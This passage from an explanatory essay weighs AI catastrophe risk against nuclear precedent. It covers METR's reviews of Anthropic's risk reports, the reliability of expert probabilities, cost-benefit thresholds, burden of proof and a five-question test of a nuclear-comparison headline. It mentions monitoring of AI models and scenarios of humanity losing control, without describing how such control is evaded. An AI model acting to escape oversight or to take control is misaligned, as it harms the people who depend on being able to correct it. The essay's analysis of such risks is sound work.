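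These two judgments are compatible, since a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its goals. But METR's reason for calling the risk low resembles only the weaker half of the physicists' case, that the bombs of the day were far too small. That reason stops applying as the technology improves. The AI argument has no equivalent of the stronger half, that losses exceed gains at any temperature.

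The AI argument is also much harder for outsiders to check than the 1946 calculation, which any physicist can redo. METR's October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than public readers would have had.

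Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, because the company could not publish everything relevant to safety. This led to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again judged the risk of a catastrophe from the July models to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says has several plausible interpretations.

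### Probabilities without a model

Without a theory, people rely on expert probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given one himself, calls such numbers wild guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use them.

They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that any trend in the deaths AI has already caused would describe today's systems, not the ones people worry about. Another is to calculate from a trusted theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but not for technology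 and politics.

That leaves personal judgment backed by a good record. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone's record can settle such a dispute. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which is better.

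That figure is so large partly because their two forecasters judge different events, most of which aren't rare, so luck hides the small difference between the forecasters. A test using only rare events would be much quicker. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because if they were right, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Such a test can catch forecasters who habitually exaggerate small risks. The more serious problem is that skill at forecasting ordinary rare events may not carry over to AI.

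#### Decisions still depend on them

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe, and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The measure is worth its cost if

p × 0.5 × $100 trillion > $10 billion

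which is true whenever p is above 0.02%. A government that accepts these figures and still rejects the measure on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were below one in 5,000. Saying so openly would let others ask why.

The example also shows that unreliable probabilities are good enough for some decisions and nearly useless for others. In the same tournament, the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.1% among superforecasters and 12% among AI specialists. Both groups should support the $10 billion measure and reject one that has the same effect but costs $10 trillion, since it is worthwhile only if p is above 20%. At $2.5 trillion the threshold is 5%, which lies between the two medians, so the groups should disagree.

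Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that "halve the chance" is also a guess, and that some restrictions might make things worse. They prefer policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk from AI were negligible. This is sensible for measures such as better cybersecurity, which has many other uses. But nobody can be confident that stronger measures are unnecessary if the risk can't be estimated.

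#### Separating ignorance from chance

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests a way to make the guesses more informative. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), he describes a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. From these, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, which gives a "belief" of 1/6. The three unseen sides could all have stars too, which gives a "plausibility" of 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures how much you don't know.

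An expert can report a forecast as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn notes that a 25% probability could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. A policymaker who heard only "25%" could not tell whether the expert claimed to know the odds or had almost no evidence either way.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a real example in an essay for TIME. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. The number reflects several basic disputes about AI that Irving expects to remain open until it is too late to change course. Irving concludes that development should pause now. Someone else could respond to the same disputes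 by wanting more research first, so reporting ignorance separately doesn't settle what to do. It does show that the disagreement is about how to act under ignorance, rather than whether 50% is right.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. They write that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong argument against, for example, banning the release of an AI model because of one person's guess. But it also applies to a company that builds a dangerous system, because the company exposes everyone else to the risk, and the belief that the system is safe may be just as controversial.

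The proof the law requires before a company can sell a product depends in large part on how much harm a mistake can do and whether anyone can undo it. A drug company must show American regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while a company can sell most software without approval.

A simple calculation shows how the required proof grows with the harm. Let B be the benefit of building something if it is safe, H the harm if it isn't, and p the chance that it isn't. Building is worthwhile if

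(1 − p)B > pH, which means p < B/(B + H)

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, a builder can go ahead with any risk below 50%. If the harm would be 100 times as large, the risk must be below about 1%, and if it would be a million times as large, the risk must be below about one in a million. Compton's supposed limit of three in a million would make sense if the end of the world were about 330,000 times as bad as having the bomb was good. As the possible harm grows, a lack of proof that the system is dangerous stops being enough to justify building it, and someone has to show that it is safe.

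Taken alone, this rule would let anyone stop any project by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000, some people feared that it would create a black hole. Physicists could answer that cosmic rays had produced more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. Anyone who warns of a harm should therefore have to describe a specific way it could happen that survives informed criticism. The builder should then have to show that it won't happen, with a margin that suits the size of the harm. Teller's warning met this standard in 1942, and his colleagues calculated whether the harm he described could happen.

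Warnings about AI arguably meet the standard of proof for much more capable future systems, but they don't yet meet it for the systems in public use. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't make humanity lose control, according to Axios. It is hard to decide when the burden of proof passes to the builder, because companies improve their models in small steps and the risk may rise between reviews.

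Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, raised the question of who should be convinced when he wrote to Bethe in March 1946, before the first underwater atomic test. He worried that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe would look very weak to an outsider. He also thought the public might turn against science if it learned how thin the argument was, and redacted safety reports invite the same reaction.

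AI companies have not fully accepted the burden. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticizes Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't provide enough assurance of safety. Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But that risk is a reason to have governments apply the requirement to every company rather than to lower the standard.

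The benefit of going ahead is also substantial. About 60 million people die each year, and AI that sped up medicine could save many of them, so each year of delay might mean more deaths. B should include those deaths. Extinction would still be far worse than a delay, because humanity could recover from a delay.

### Five tests for a nuclear comparison

Anyone who says AI is comparable to nuclear weapons should be able to answer five questions. Engadget's May 2023 headline, "AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war", is a good test case because it makes the comparison directly.

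| Test | Engadget's headline |
|---|---|
| What kind of AI, and by when? | It says only "AI", which readers could take to mean the chatbots of 2023, and gives no date. |
| Comparable in which sense, and to which nuclear event? | "On par" could refer to deaths, likelihood or priority. |
| How would the harm happen, without relying on nuclear weapons themselves? | No explanation, so a nuclear war that AI started might count. |
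| How likely is it, and does the number come from data, a model or judgment? | No number. The evidence is a list of signatures. |
| What finding would make the claim less credible? | None, because the claim is too vague to conflict with any finding. |

The headline fails all five. That doesn't count against the statement it reported on, which only called for the risk to be a global priority. As the $10 billion example shows, a fairly small chance of catastrophe can justify making it one.

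Few headlines have room to answer every question, but one that compares AI with nuclear weapons can give a date and a death toll and make clear that the ratio comes from people's judgment. For example, an accurate headline about the 2022 tournament might read, "Superforecasters say nuclear weapons are twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100". The article would still have to explain how AI could kill so many people and what evidence would change the forecasters' minds.
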